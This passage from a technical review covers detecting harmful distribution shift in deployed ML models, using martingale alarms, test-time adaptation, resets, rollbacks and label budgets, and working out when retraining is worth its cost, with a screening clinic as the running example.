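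In a test on survey data about medical expenses, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the covariate shift had made the model's prediction intervals more reliable, while WATCH raised none. On three datasets with harmful concept shifts, WATCH needed 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. But their test directly checks whether the risk has risen. An alarm from WATCH shows that the errors no longer follow the expected pattern, but it doesn't measure how much worse the model is.

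WATCH reweights old cases and leaves the network's parameters unchanged, so these results do not cover a model that keeps training. The bets are fair only if the p-values are independent of one another as well as evenly spread, and the original theorem lacked a condition that ensures this. Prinster and colleagues found the gap when they used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to review the theory. The correction did not affect their experiments.

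### When the monitored errors are not independent

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model learns from the same errors that its monitor uses. The task is forecasting, where the true values become available once the forecast period has passed. Three frozen models predicted the next 96 values of five series: weather, road traffic, electricity use and the temperatures of two electrical transformers. A small adapter learned to rescale and shift these forecasts. Each forecast's error updated both the adapter and a martingale, which raised an alarm when its wealth reached 20. If the scores are exchangeable, at most about 5% of runs should ever reach that level.

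In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026), Han and Qu reported that all 135 runs without injected faults raised at least one alarm. A higher threshold would not have helped, because the alarm still went off in all 90 recorded runs tested with a threshold of one million. The software was not at fault either, since it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs on exchangeable synthetic data.

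Real series may change, so Han and colleagues also ran a simulation in which nothing changed. They suspected the overlap between forecasts. With hourly data, a forecast made at noon covers the next 96 hours, and one made at 1 p.m. covers 95 of the same hours. One odd hour therefore affects 96 scores in a row, and the bettor profits from the repetition. If each forecast covers $m$ steps and the random errors at different times are independent, scores $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(m-k)/m$, which is 0.99 for neighbouring scores when $m = 96$. Han and colleagues prove that such scores are not exchangeable, even if the forecaster knows the true process.

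The simulation compared overlapping labels with labels that had fresh random errors for every forecast. Each version had 60 runs of 20,000 steps. The last two columns compare short sequences with the same number of scores, taken 96 steps apart or at consecutive steps.

| Forecaster | Labels | Runs with a false alarm | Short sequences with a false alarm, spaced | Short sequences with a false alarm, consecutive |
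|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the truth | Fresh | 2–3 of 60 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Knows the truth | Overlapping | 58–59 of 60 | 0.9% | 73.5% |
| Still learning | Fresh | 1–2 of 60 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Still learning | Overlapping | 54–55 of 60 | 0.3% | 71.9% |

Spacing the scores 96 steps apart removes the overlap. This provably restores Ville's limit for the forecaster that knows the truth, but no such proof exists for the learning adapter, because its state carries information from every earlier label.

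Adaptation caused false alarms in another simulation. The adapter was still learning how large its errors normally were, so new scores kept looking unusual, and every run raised between 33 and 42 false alarms. Letting the adapter settle for 2,000 steps instead of 500 before starting the monitor removed them all. On the real series, the frozen models' errors also set off the martingale, in 45 of 45 runs with one way of scaling the errors and 39 of 45 with another, so adaptation was not the main cause of the alarms there.

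False alarms reduced forecast accuracy because each one made the adapter learn faster for 50 steps. On the weather series with delayed true values, this response increased the average squared error in all 20 repeats with each of the three forecasting models. For one model, the error rose from 0.29 to 0.52.

### Changes that adaptation hides

Han and colleagues then added a lasting change to the real series and used a related monitor that repeatedly starts new rounds of betting. Within 960 steps, it raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when given the frozen models' errors and in none when given the adapter's. In the 45 matching runs without the change, it raised no alarms on the frozen models' errors. The adapter had adjusted to the change within 96 steps, but the frozen models' scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level after 2,000 steps.

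The adapter's monitor raised no alarm, and sometimes none was needed. On four of the series, the adapter's error after the change was 16% to 73% of the frozen model's. On the weather series, however, it was 2 to 323 times the frozen model's. An operator who looked only at the adapter's errors would also have missed that the data had changed, which matters for deciding when to retrain.

Over whole test periods, the adapter usually did worse than no adaptation. Han and colleagues compared it with the frozen models under two kinds of feedback that an operator could have in practice. When the adapter waited for all 96 true values of a forecast, it did worse in all 15 comparisons, and its median error was 60% higher than the frozen model's. When it used each value as it arrived, it did worse in 14 of 15, and its median error was 34% higher. When it was given true values from the future, as in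 some earlier studies, it did better in 12 of 15. Testing with such unrealistic feedback would therefore have made the adapter look useful even though it usually made forecasts worse under realistic conditions.

ORCA, another adapter that corrects frozen forecasts, did better and beat the frozen models in all 12 comparisons outside the weather series. Its errors still set off the martingale in all 45 runs, so the monitor can fail even when adaptation works.

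### What carries over to classifiers adapted without labels

The alarm failed in 58 of 60 runs on forecasting data whose labels overlap almost completely. Each woman has her own diagnosis, so the clinic should not expect its own alarm to fail that often. But mammograms can still depend on one another, because four come from the same woman, images in a batch may share normalisation statistics, and every update carries forward the effects of earlier images. A monitor that assumes exchangeability could therefore raise too many false alarms, and we cannot predict how often from the forecasting results.

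Hidden changes are probably a greater danger without labels. The forecasting monitor compared true errors with the adapter's learned estimate of their size. An entropy monitor does not measure errors, so a classifier's entropy can return to normal while the classifier still makes all the same mistakes.

The adapter lost 29 of 30 comparisons, but this does not show that Tent or EATA would lose to a frozen classifier, because those methods learn from a different signal. The false alarms also do not refute Schirmer and colleagues' method, which relies on Assumption 1 instead of exchangeability.

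### Testing the alarm before relying on it

The clinic can run a frozen copy of the model on the same images and monitor both versions. This doubles the number of predictions, but takes little extra computation at 1,000 images a week. If only the frozen copy's monitor raises an alarm, the images have probably changed, and adaptation has either corrected the problem or hidden it. The clinic needs labels to find out which. If only the adapted model's monitor raises an alarm, the updates are the more likely cause. The frozen copy gives a clearer signal of change, but its monitor can still raise false alarms if the images depend on one another.

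The clinic can measure false alarms by replaying periods in which labels later confirmed that the model was still good enough. Some of these periods should include harmless changes, such as a different mix of patients, and others should include no change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) measures false alarms on streams known to be harmless because the theoretical limit on false alarms may not hold for its monitor, which compares every new case with the same reference set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, new cases will keep looking unusual.

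A single replay without a false alarm is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. Even after 20 independent replays without one, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be 14% per replay, and it would take about 60 such replays to lower that figure to 5%. Each replay should last as long as the planned deployment, because a false alarm has more chances to occur in a longer run.

Replaying the images in random order can help find the cause. Shuffling makes the images exchangeable, so frequent alarms on them point to the adapter or the software. In Han and colleagues' simulation, the complete system raised alarms in all 60 shuffled runs, but in only 1 of 60 when the adapter stopped learning its own settings. The clinic should shuffle the order of the women and keep each woman's images together.

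The clinic should also test whether the alarm detects real failures by causing some on a copy of the stream. It could add noise to the images, raise the learning rate until the model collapses, or insert a few poisoned inputs. It could also simulate the new guideline by changing the labels but not the images, though a label-free alarm cannot detect that change.

Testing a safeguard against one kind of failure is not enough. Han and colleagues tested a simple one that limits or skips updates after extreme errors. When they put isolated spikes in 5% of the delayed feedback, the adapter's error changed by about 1% or less on the four series other than weather. When the feedback instead stuck at one value for a continuous block covering the same share of the data, the error rose to between 1.9 and 8.3 times its normal level.

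Spacing out the observations makes them less dependent but slows detection. The clinic could start with one score per woman, check how strongly neighbouring scores correlate, and widen the gaps until the correlation is close to zero. With the constant bet from the earlier example, an alarm at a wealth of 20 needs 12 scores. Collecting them takes 12 women at one score per woman, but 192 women, or about four days of screening, at one score per batch of 64 images.

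Spacing out the scores can reduce false alarms without making the scores independent, because the monitor places fewer bets. When Han and colleagues' live monitor read only every 96th score, the number of real runs with an alarm fell from 45 of 45 to 10 or 11, but alarms per score fell by only 42% with immediate feedback and 17% with delayed feedback.

A monitor can have a low false-alarm rate because it has stopped working. One betting rule Han and colleagues tried gained wealth only when a p-value was below 0.077. It raised false alarms in 5 of 90 runs, close to the 4.5 that Ville's inequality allows. But by 60% of the way through each run, it had lost so much wealth that it could hardly have raised an alarm within the next 960 steps, however much the data changed.

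The clinic should therefore measure the detection delay for every injected failure, at different points in a long stream. It should also count the failures that the alarm misses before a fixed deadline, because an average over successful detections leaves out the worst cases. When Han and colleagues ran their live monitor on the frozen models' errors, it eventually detected the lasting change in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay of 405 or 501 steps depending on the feedback. Those medians exclude the two runs it missed. It also raised an alarm in 8 of the 45 runs without the change.

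## Responding to an alarm without retraining

An alarm shows that something may be wrong, but rarely shows what to do about it. Several responses cost less than retraining: stopping adaptation, resetting the model, returning to a saved version, handing cases to people and buying labels. Cost is not the only consideration, however. If a clinic's alarm concerns missed cancers, radiologists should take over the decisions at once, while the model runs without influencing them and the clinic investigates. The clinic should save the model's current parameters and normalisation statistics before changing the model, because a reset would erase the evidence of what went wrong.

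### Stopping adaptation

Switching adaptation off prevents further damage from wrong predictions or poisoned images, but doesn't undo earlier damage. The clinic can check whether stopping is enough by running the stopped model and the frozen copy on the same labelled cases. If the frozen copy does better, the damage remains and the model needs a reset. If the stopped model does better but its error rate keeps rising, the data are probably still shifting, and adaptation may have been useful.

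### Resetting on a schedule

Press and colleagues proposed the simplest reset scheme, RDumb, alongside their long benchmark of gradually changing image damage. RDumb adapts the model with EATA's filters but not its penalty, and resets every adapted parameter to its source value every 1,000 batches. They chose this interval using kinds of damage excluded from the main test.

RDumb scored 49.3% on the easy level, 38.9% on the medium level and 9.6% on the hard level. It outperformed EATA, the best of the other methods in that test, on every level. Without resets, RDumb's underlying method scored lower than the frozen model on the medium and hard levels.

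The right interval depends on the stream. At 1,000 images a week in batches of 64, the clinic would reset its model about every 15 months, which could be far too late. A fixed schedule can also reset a model that is doing well. Lim and colleagues compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard level. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 percentage points, while those that helped raised it by an average of 4.32 points. After a harmful reset, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets.

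### Resetting when predictions narrow

Lim and colleagues' own scheme, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR, March 2026), decides after each batch whether to reset and how much of the network to restore:

1. It averages the model's raw outputs over the batch and converts them into class probabilities $\hat p_1,\dots,\hat p_C$. The concentration of the predictions is
$$S_t=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\hat p_c\ln\hat p_c.$$
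With 1,000 classes, this is −6.9 if the probabilities are equal and 0 if one class has all the probability.
2. It compares $S_t$ with a moving average of earlier values, $\bar S_{t-1}$, and resets as soon as $S_t>\bar S_{t-1}$.
3. It restores a share of the layers, counting back from the output, because wrong labels tend to damage the last layers first. For a ResNet-50, the share is
$$r_t=\min\bigl(1,\;0.5+20\,(S_t-\bar S_{t-1})\bigr).$$
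An excess of 0.01 resets 70% of the layers, and an excess of 0.025 or more resets them all.
4. After a reset, the moving average restarts at a deliberately high value, which gives the model time to adapt before another reset can occur.

Another penalty pulls parameters that mattered under earlier conditions towards their past averages, so that a reset loses less of what the model has learned. The penalty is stronger when the predictions of the adapted and source models differ more often.

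The next table shows the results for a ResNet-50 adapted with ROID, one of the more stable methods on this benchmark.

| Resets | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, for comparison | 33.89% | 16.87% | 1.27% |
| None | 49.88% | 40.47% | 12.48% |
| All layers, every 1,000 batches | 49.69% | 40.05% | 15.41% |
| ASR | 51.41% | 42.80% | 22.21% |

On the hard level, ASR's worst result in the nine runs (20.40%) was higher than the fixed schedule's best (17.98%), so the gain is not due to one lucky run. ASR's advantage was smaller on a vision transformer, where it scored 28.09% against 25.72%.

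Lim and colleagues also tested the parts of the scheme, using a single run at each level. On the hard level, ASR reached 21.36%. Replacing its trigger with the best fixed interval tested, 20,000 batches, gave 17.16%, and resetting all layers each time gave 15.99%. But always resetting the last half of the layers gave 20.80%, so the formula for what share of layers to reset adds little, and an operator could use the simpler rule.

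Resetting a model in response to its state is not necessarily better than resetting it on a schedule. Adding SAR's trigger, which resets the model when its predictions become extremely confident, lowered ROID's accuracy on the hard level from 11.81% to 5.29%.

ASR's trigger also does not prove that a model is collapsing. Concentration varies from batch to batch, so once the moving average has settled, ordinary variation may be enough to cause a reset. Lim and colleagues found that such extra resets improved accuracy on one of their streams, but a screening clinic might get far too many. Suppose the model's outputs for a typical batch average a 4% probability of cancer, which gives a concentration of −0.168. A batch averaging 3% has a concentration of −0.135, and ASR would reset the whole network at its published settings. A difference that small is mostly chance, since a batch of 64 images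 comes from only 16 women.

### Better than the frozen model but still unfit for use

With ASR, the ResNet-50 was right 17 times as often as the frozen model on the hard level, but it still misclassified 78% of images. The frozen model was right only 1.27% of the time, so almost any working model would beat it. Both models would fall far short of a fixed requirement, such as an error rate of at most 10%.

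A reset repairs only damage that adaptation caused. It has failed if the same decline soon returns, or if new labels show that the error rate is above the limit even at the model's best point between resets. Sometimes resets don't help. With a very small vision transformer, ROID's accuracy on the hard level was 0.10%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, whether it used no resets, the fixed schedule or ASR.

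### Returning to a saved version

If the clinic saves a copy of the adapted model whenever a labelled check shows that it is good enough, the clinic can return to that copy instead of the source model and keep the useful part of the adaptation.

The most recent copy is not necessarily safe, because the model may have been declining before the alarm. Lim and colleagues' penalty, for example, relies on saved averages of past parameters. In one test they delayed each reset until the concentration was 0.01 above its moving average, which let more damaged parameters into the saved averages. On four kinds of damage repeated 20 times, the delay lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 28.3%, below the 35.9% that the same adaptation method scored without any resets.

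The clinic should therefore return to the latest version that passed a check with true labels. That version may be months old, and if the clinic saved it before scanner B arrived, it has not adapted to that scanner's images. The rollback has failed if the restored version does no better than the source model on recent labelled cases.

### Undoing adaptation for single cases

Some methods already restore the source model before each new case, so errors cannot accumulate, but adaptation can still harm the case being processed. *Should This Case Be Adapted?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examined this problem in segmentation, where a model marks the pixels that belong to an organ. The study measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 1 when the predicted and true areas coincide and 0 when they don't overlap. On 230 heart scans from a manufacturer whose scans were not in the training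 data, adaptation changed the average Dice score by only 0.00006 but made the segmentation worse in 58.7% of cases.

One remedy compares the source model's prediction with the prediction after one adaptation step. It measures prediction fragmentation, meaning how many separate regions have changed and what share of pixels they contain. Many scattered changes suggest that adaptation is unstable on this case, while one connected change is more likely to be a real correction. Depending on thresholds set on labelled cases, the method keeps adapting, stops early or returns to the source prediction.

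The next table compares the rule with always taking three adaptation steps, the number that turned out to do the least harm. The harmful share is the fraction of the changed area where the prediction became less accurate, averaged over cases. Cases without change count as zero.

| | Dice, heart | Harmful share, heart | Dice, prostate | Harmful share, prostate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.849 | 0% | 0.738 | 0% |
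| Three steps for every case | 0.850 | 12.9% | 0.751 | 17.1% |
| Case-by-case rule | 0.849 | 1.3% | 0.739 | 9.9% |

The rule cut the share of heart scans that adaptation made worse from 58.7% to 20.0%, largely by reverting 130 of the 230 cases to the source model's prediction. Its average Dice score on these scans was no better than without adaptation. On the prostate scans, the rule removed nearly all of the improvement from adaptation. Using the source model without adaptation would have given almost the same accuracy on both sets and made no scans worse.

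Fragmentation correlated moderately with the harmful share, at 0.50 to 0.60 on three benchmarks. Neither it nor any other signal Wang and colleagues tested predicted which cases would lose accuracy, as measured by the Dice score. With more aggressive adaptation on street scenes, the correlation with the number of changed regions turned slightly negative. Wang and colleagues also made some design choices while looking at evaluation data, so the heart results may be somewhat optimistic. The rule as it stands cannot be applied to the screening classifier, which gives each image a single score and so has no changed regions to count.

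### Handing cases to people

Human readers can take all the cases or only those on which the model is least reliable. Suppose the model is wrong for 120 of 1,000 women. If the 200 most uncertain cases include 70 of those mistakes, handing them over leaves 50 mistakes among 800 women, and the model's error rate falls from 12% to 6.25%. But if adaptation has made the model equally confident in right and wrong answers, the 200 most uncertain cases will contain only about 24 mistakes, and the error rate on the rest will still be about 12%.

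When a clinic hands some cases over to human readers, it should label a random sample of the cases the model keeps. The partial handover has failed if the error rate in that sample remains above the limit, or if the readers cannot keep up. At 250 women a week, handing over a fifth of cases means 50 extra readings a week. When one scanner or one group of women accounts for most of the mistakes, handing over all the cases from that scanner or group is usually better than using the model's uncertainty to choose cases.

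### Using labels to decide when to adapt

A few labels can show whether adaptation helps on a particular batch. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, published in October, introduced PORTAL for this purpose:

1. The unchanged model and several alternatives predict every image in the batch. One alternative recomputes the normalisation statistics, another averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image, and a third does both.
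2. PORTAL sets some images aside for labelling and groups them by the answers they received, for instance all those that the unchanged model calls a dog and an alternative calls a horse. One label checks all the alternatives at once.
3. It requests labels from the groups that are most likely to change which alternative is in the lead.
4. It stops when the remaining labels could not change the leader, or when the possible gain is worth less than another label. The leader then predicts the images that were not set aside.

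The fourth step uses a bound on what more labels could achieve. If the leader is ahead of a single rival by $d$ percentage points, and the standard deviation of that estimate is $s$, further labels can raise expected accuracy by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d^2+s^2}-d}{2}.$$

With a lead of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3, the gain from another label is half a point on this batch. PORTAL stops if the operator would not pay for a label to get that gain.

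The main test used PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with a model trained only on the photographs. Recomputing the statistics and averaging over mirror images worked well when the styles were mixed or arrived one after another. When the images arrived grouped by class, this method scored 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model. PORTAL scored 51.28%, almost 29 points above the method but only 0.4 points above the unchanged model, so its main benefit on this stream was avoiding a bad choice of method.

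In other tests, the value of choosing depended on how often adaptation helped:

- On a recorded PACS stream, always using the alternative lowered accuracy by 5.80 points. Using it only when it made fewer mistakes on three labelled images per batch raised accuracy by 2.26 points, or 1.79 if those images are left out of the score.
- On VLCS, another set of photographs from several sources, choosing reduced a loss of 11.26 points to 0.35, which was still slightly worse than never adapting.
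- On 750,000 damaged photographs from ImageNet-C, always using the alternative gained 1.41 points and choosing gained 0.59. The labels made the result worse here, because the alternative was usually the right choice.

Zhang and colleagues also show that collecting more labels can make a wrong choice more likely if the labels are unrepresentative. Suppose an adapted model is 2 points better than the unchanged one overall, but looks 1 point worse on the kinds of case that get labels. If the two models disagree on about 4% of cases, the chance of wrongly rejecting the adapted model rises from about 69% with 100 labels to 98% with 1,600. A clinic that had biopsy results only for recalled women could make this mistake.

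PORTAL needs the labels before it issues the batch's predictions, so the clinic would have to use radiologists' readings instead of confirmed diagnoses.

### Using labels to correct the model

Labels can also train the model directly. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) spreads a small label budget over a long stream. For each batch, it counts the predictions whose entropy is below a fixed limit and requests one label if the count is high compared with recent batches. The reasoning is that a correction is more useful when adaptation is going fairly well than when the model's predictions are nearly random.

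The budget is a share $r$ of batches. If the system has bought $u$ labels before batch $t$, it adjusts its target rate to

$$r+\frac{rt-u}{H},$$

where $H$ sets how quickly it catches up. With a budget of one label for every two batches, the system should have about 50 labels after 100 batches. If it has 40 and $H$ is 50, the target rate rises from 50% to 70%, and it labels a batch whose count is among the highest 70% of recent ones.

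For each image in the batch, the system compares the current model's predictions with those of a slowly moving average of past models, and picks the image where they differ most. It then updates the model using the ordinary loss on that image's label and entropy minimisation on the batch.

On ImageNet-K, a benchmark with naturally occurring shifts, WISE-ATTA had an error rate of 57.2% with at most one label for every two batches. An earlier method, EATTA, had 58.0% with one label per batch, and two others had 58.1% and 58.2% with three labels per batch. The difference in accuracy is small, so WISE-ATTA's main advantage is that it needs fewer labels.

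At the clinic's 16 batches a week, this budget would allow eight labels. They could help keep a working model stable, but Huzaifa and colleagues' rule is a poor guide after an alarm, because a collapsed model is also confident. The labelled images are not a random sample, so the clinic should first draw a separate random sample to estimate the error rate. If the error rate on that sample stays above the limit after several rounds of updates, using labels to correct the model has failed.

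### A system that chooses the response

Drift2Act, a system published by Lamaakal and colleagues in March 2026, combines most of these responses. It lets a model run only while an upper bound on the model's recent error rate is within the limit. It uses unlabelled inputs and delayed labels to estimate whether there is no shift, covariate shift, concept shift or a shift in one subgroup.

While the bound is within the limit, Drift2Act may do nothing, recalibrate, adapt or buy labels. If the bound exceeds the limit, it hands cases over immediately and schedules a return to a validated version. It schedules retraining instead if it has returned to an earlier version too recently. Within the limit, it picks the action with the highest expected benefit minus weighted cost, using these values:

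| Action | Cost | Benefit under covariate shift | Benefit under concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Adapt | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Buy labels | 0.05 each | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Hand cases over | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Return to a saved version | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Retrain | 12.0 | 0.85 | 1.05 |

A benefit of 1 means that the error rate is ten percentage points lower 150 steps later. If the system assigns a probability of 80% to covariate shift and 20% to concept shift, the expected benefit is 0.62 for adaptation and 0.32 for recalibration. Adaptation is the better choice if a unit of cost counts for less than 0.375 units of benefit. Otherwise, recalibration is better.

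Lamaakal and colleagues assigned the costs themselves and estimated the benefits from simulated shifts. They set the cost of retraining equal to that of 240 labels, but the real ratio in a hospital may be very different. Some of the estimated benefits are also hard to explain. Under concept shift, for example, switching to an older version supposedly lowers the error rate by six points, although no older version has learned the new rule.

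On tissue slides from several hospitals, with a limit of 20% on the error rate, the paper reports these results:

| Policy | Total cost | Steps above the limit | Steps until recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise alarms only | 3.2 | 46 | 210 |
| Always adapt | 58.0 | 3 | 74 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 41.5 | 9 | 96 |
| Drift2Act without the bound | 18.7 | 7 | 98 |
| Drift2Act | 24.6 | 0 | 62 |

These figures conflict with the paper's own definitions. Recovery time counts the steps from the start of a shift until the error rate is within the limit, so a system that took 62 steps to recover must have spent about 62 steps above the limit, but the reported figure is zero. Each adaptation adds 1.0 to the total cost, so a total of 58 for the policy that adapts at every step implies a stream of only 58 steps, but that policy supposedly took 74 steps to recover.

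The published formula for the bound also requires more labels than Drift2Act requests. Showing that the error rate is at most 20% takes about 180 labels with no mistakes at the first step, and about 370 by step 1,000. Drift2Act requests at most 64 at a time, and even if all 64 predictions are correct, the bound is 31%. If Drift2Act followed the formula, it would hand cases over throughout the test.

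The reported costs and violations are therefore not reliable evidence that Drift2Act works. The clinic can still follow Drift2Act's order of actions by protecting patients first, then undoing recent changes, and then considering retraining.

### Choosing the next step

The next table applies that order to the screening clinic. Any error rates in it should be estimated using labels from a random sample of recent cases. Before retraining, the clinic should try the source model, the latest validated version and a freshly reset adapted model, each with a suitable threshold.

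| Evidence | Likely cause | Next step | Sign that only retraining is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label-free alarm, but labels show that the error rate is within the limit | A harmless shift or a false alarm | Keep the model and correct the monitor | None, since the model is still good enough |
| The adapted model's predictions narrow, but the frozen copy's do not | Collapse or poisoned inputs | Stop adapting, reset and inspect recent inputs | The decline returns after each reset, and the frozen copy is above the limit |
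| The adapted model does worse than the frozen copy, which is within the limit | Harmful adaptation | Use the frozen copy | The frozen copy later exceeds the limit, and adaptation still does not help |
| The model ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Shifted scores or a change in how common cancer is | Identify the cause, then recalibrate or move the threshold | No threshold keeps both missed cancers and needless recalls within their limits |
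| Mistakes are concentrated on one scanner or in one group | A shift in that subgroup | Hand that group to readers and try a separate threshold | No available version meets the limit for the group, and readers cannot take it permanently |
| The images look the same, but their correct answers have changed | A new guideline or another concept shift | Stop adapting, hand over affected cases and relabel old ones | Recalibration with the new labels does not meet the limit |
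| The source, saved and adapted versions all appear to exceed the limit | Features that no longer separate the classes | Let readers decide and buy more random labels | The lower confidence bound on every version's error rate is above the limit |

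## Deciding when retraining is worth its cost

An alarm shows at most that the current model has become worse. Retraining is worthwhile only if the new model is better by enough, and for long enough, to justify the labeling, computing and validation it requires and to outweigh the harm from any new mistakes.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a company uses an adapting model to route 10,000 customer messages a day, and each misrouted message costs $0.50 of staff time. The model's error rate is 11% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. A retrained model would have a steady error rate of 8%, and the whole project would cost $30,000.

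One percentage point of error costs $50 a day. The new model would therefore save $150 a day at first, and the daily saving would grow by $5 every day. After $t$ days it would have saved

$$150\,t + 2.5\,t^2$$

dollars, which reaches $30,000 after about 84 days. If the company plans to replace the whole system in 60 days, it would get back only $18,000.

| Change to the assumptions | Retraining repays itself after |
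|---|---|
| None | 84 days |
| Adaptation halts the rise and holds the old model at 11% | 200 days |
| The new model's error rate also rises by 0.1 points a day | 200 days |
| The new model's error rate rises by 0.05 points a day | 106 days |
| Adaptation holds the old model at 11%, and the new one's error rate rises by 0.1 points a day | Never |
| The new model enters service 30 days after the decision | 95 days after the decision |
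| The new model makes 200 new mistakes a day that cost an extra $0.50 each | 100 days |

In the "never" case, the new model saves $2,250 over 30 days and then loses its lead. The last row allows for negative flips, which are cases that only the old model gets right. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes this risk for model updates. Such mistakes may cost more because staff do not expect them.

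The company should also compare retraining with cheaper repairs. If recalibration cost $3,000 and removed half of the initial three-point gap, it would pay for itself in 40 days. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied 1.35 million loans and priced a retraining at five times a recalibration. A policy that chose among retraining, recalibrating and doing nothing cost about 73% less than retraining every year, though the model ranked borrowers modestly less well. The prices were assumptions, and the policy's thresholds were set using the same years on which it was evaluated.

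Retraining can pay for itself and still come too early. Suppose every new model starts with an error rate of 8%, which rises by 0.1 percentage points a day. If the company retrains every $T$ days, retraining and the rise in errors together cost an average of $30{,}000/T + 2.5\,T$ dollars a day. This cost is lowest when $T$ is about 110 days, by which time the error rate has reached 19%. When the error rate is 11%, the cheapest plan would be to wait another 80 days.

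### Retraining as a series of decisions

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the cost of a whole schedule as one sum. At each of $T$ time steps, the operator may retrain at a cost $c$. The model then makes $N$ predictions, and each error costs $e$. If the operator retrains $n$ times, the expected total is

$$C = c\,n + eN\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_{i(t),\,t},$$

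where $i(t)$ is the step at which the current model was trained and $E_{i,t}$ is the error rate at step $t$ of a model trained at step $i$. For a model that adapts, $E_{i,t}$ would have to be the error rate with adaptation switched on.

The schedule depends on the ratio $\alpha = c/(eN)$. For the message company, with one step per day, this is $30{,}000/5{,}000 = 6$. To be worth its cost, retraining must therefore reduce the error rate by a total of 600 percentage points summed over days, such as three points for 200 days or six points for 100 days.

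Regol and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the best number of retrainings,

$$n^* \le T - \sqrt{\alpha/L},$$

where $L$ is the most that one further step of training data can change the error rate at any step. For a freshly trained model with $\alpha=6$ and $L$ equal to 0.1 percentage points, the limit rules out retraining over any period of up to 77 days. Over a year, however, it allows 287 retrainings, which is no help. On one artificial dataset, it ruled out retraining only when $\alpha$ was above 0.96, although the best schedule contained no retraining from about 0.5. Even that calculation used the largest value of $L$ observed in the data, which an operator would not know in advance.

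### Forecasting the benefit

To find the best schedule, the operator would need the error rates of models that do not exist yet. Regol and colleagues' method, the Uncertainty-Performance Forecaster (UPF), predicts them from earlier models:

1. Before deployment, the operator trains models on successive past datasets and tests each on later ones. In the main experiments, this gave 21 error rates.
2. A linear regression uses these results to predict the error rate of any model at any later step. Its inputs are the training date, the test date, the time between them and how far the average inputs have recently moved. UPF also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
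3. At each step, UPF forecasts the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, allowing for later retrainings. It retrains if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining.
4. The operator adds each new labelled result to the regression before the next decision.

An earlier method, CARA, estimates how much worse the current model has become on the inputs it now receives. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*. If the prices of studio flats change, the model makes more errors on recent sales, but retraining would hardly help these customers. CARA therefore gives more weight to errors on labelled cases that resemble the new inputs. It then subtracts the same estimate for the model's training data, and the difference is the cost of staleness.

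One version of CARA retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when the accumulated cost does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have given the lowest cost on past data. The subtraction assumes that the task has not become harder. If the clinic's new scanner produced noisier images, CARA would count all the extra errors as staleness, even if a retrained model would make just as many.

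Regol and colleagues compared UPF with CARA and with three detectors that trigger retraining when the data or the errors change. Each test had eight decisions. The table shows how much more each approach cost than the best possible schedule, averaged over a range of retraining costs. For the detectors and CARA, it shows the result for the version that did best on each dataset, though an operator could not have known beforehand which version that would be.

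| Dataset | Best detector | Best CARA version | UPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 16.0% | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Flight delays | 18.2% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Fake reviews | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Game reviews | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Wildlife photographs | 49.6% | 50.3% | 22.1% |
| Artificial, inputs shift | 4.5% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| Artificial, correct answers shift | 20.1% | 15.8% | 6.5% |

UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, though sometimes by a tiny margin. It also retrained too rarely in some cases. On the electricity data with a low retraining cost ($\alpha=0.1$), it retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. The comparison with CARA is not quite fair, because Regol and colleagues left out the subtraction.

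UPF reportedly tolerates a badly estimated $\alpha$, but the only test of this used the game reviews, where the choice of method made little difference. A sudden collapse would be a harder test, because UPF extrapolates from past trends.

In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's tests on three real datasets, the threshold version of CARA cost 6% to 26% more than the best schedule, while ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, cost 74% to 286% more. But these costs are based on CARA's own estimate of staleness, not on the models' actual mistakes. Averaged over all retraining costs, ADWIN was more accurate on all three datasets. On the forest-cover data, ADWIN reached 80% accuracy with 43 retrainings, while CARA reached 66% with 17. CARA may still suit an operator whose retraining is expensive, but these results don't show the gain in accuracy that the paper's abstract describes.

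### Fixed schedules and drift detectors

Retraining on a fixed schedule can be hard to beat, even though it ignores both the data and the costs. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared three policies, each with a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and allowed for the delay before a new model enters service. One policy retrained at regular intervals, one when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and one when ADWIN detected a change in the errors. The table shows accuracy after the shift on artificial data, with the model frozen between retrainings.

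| Policy | Sudden shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
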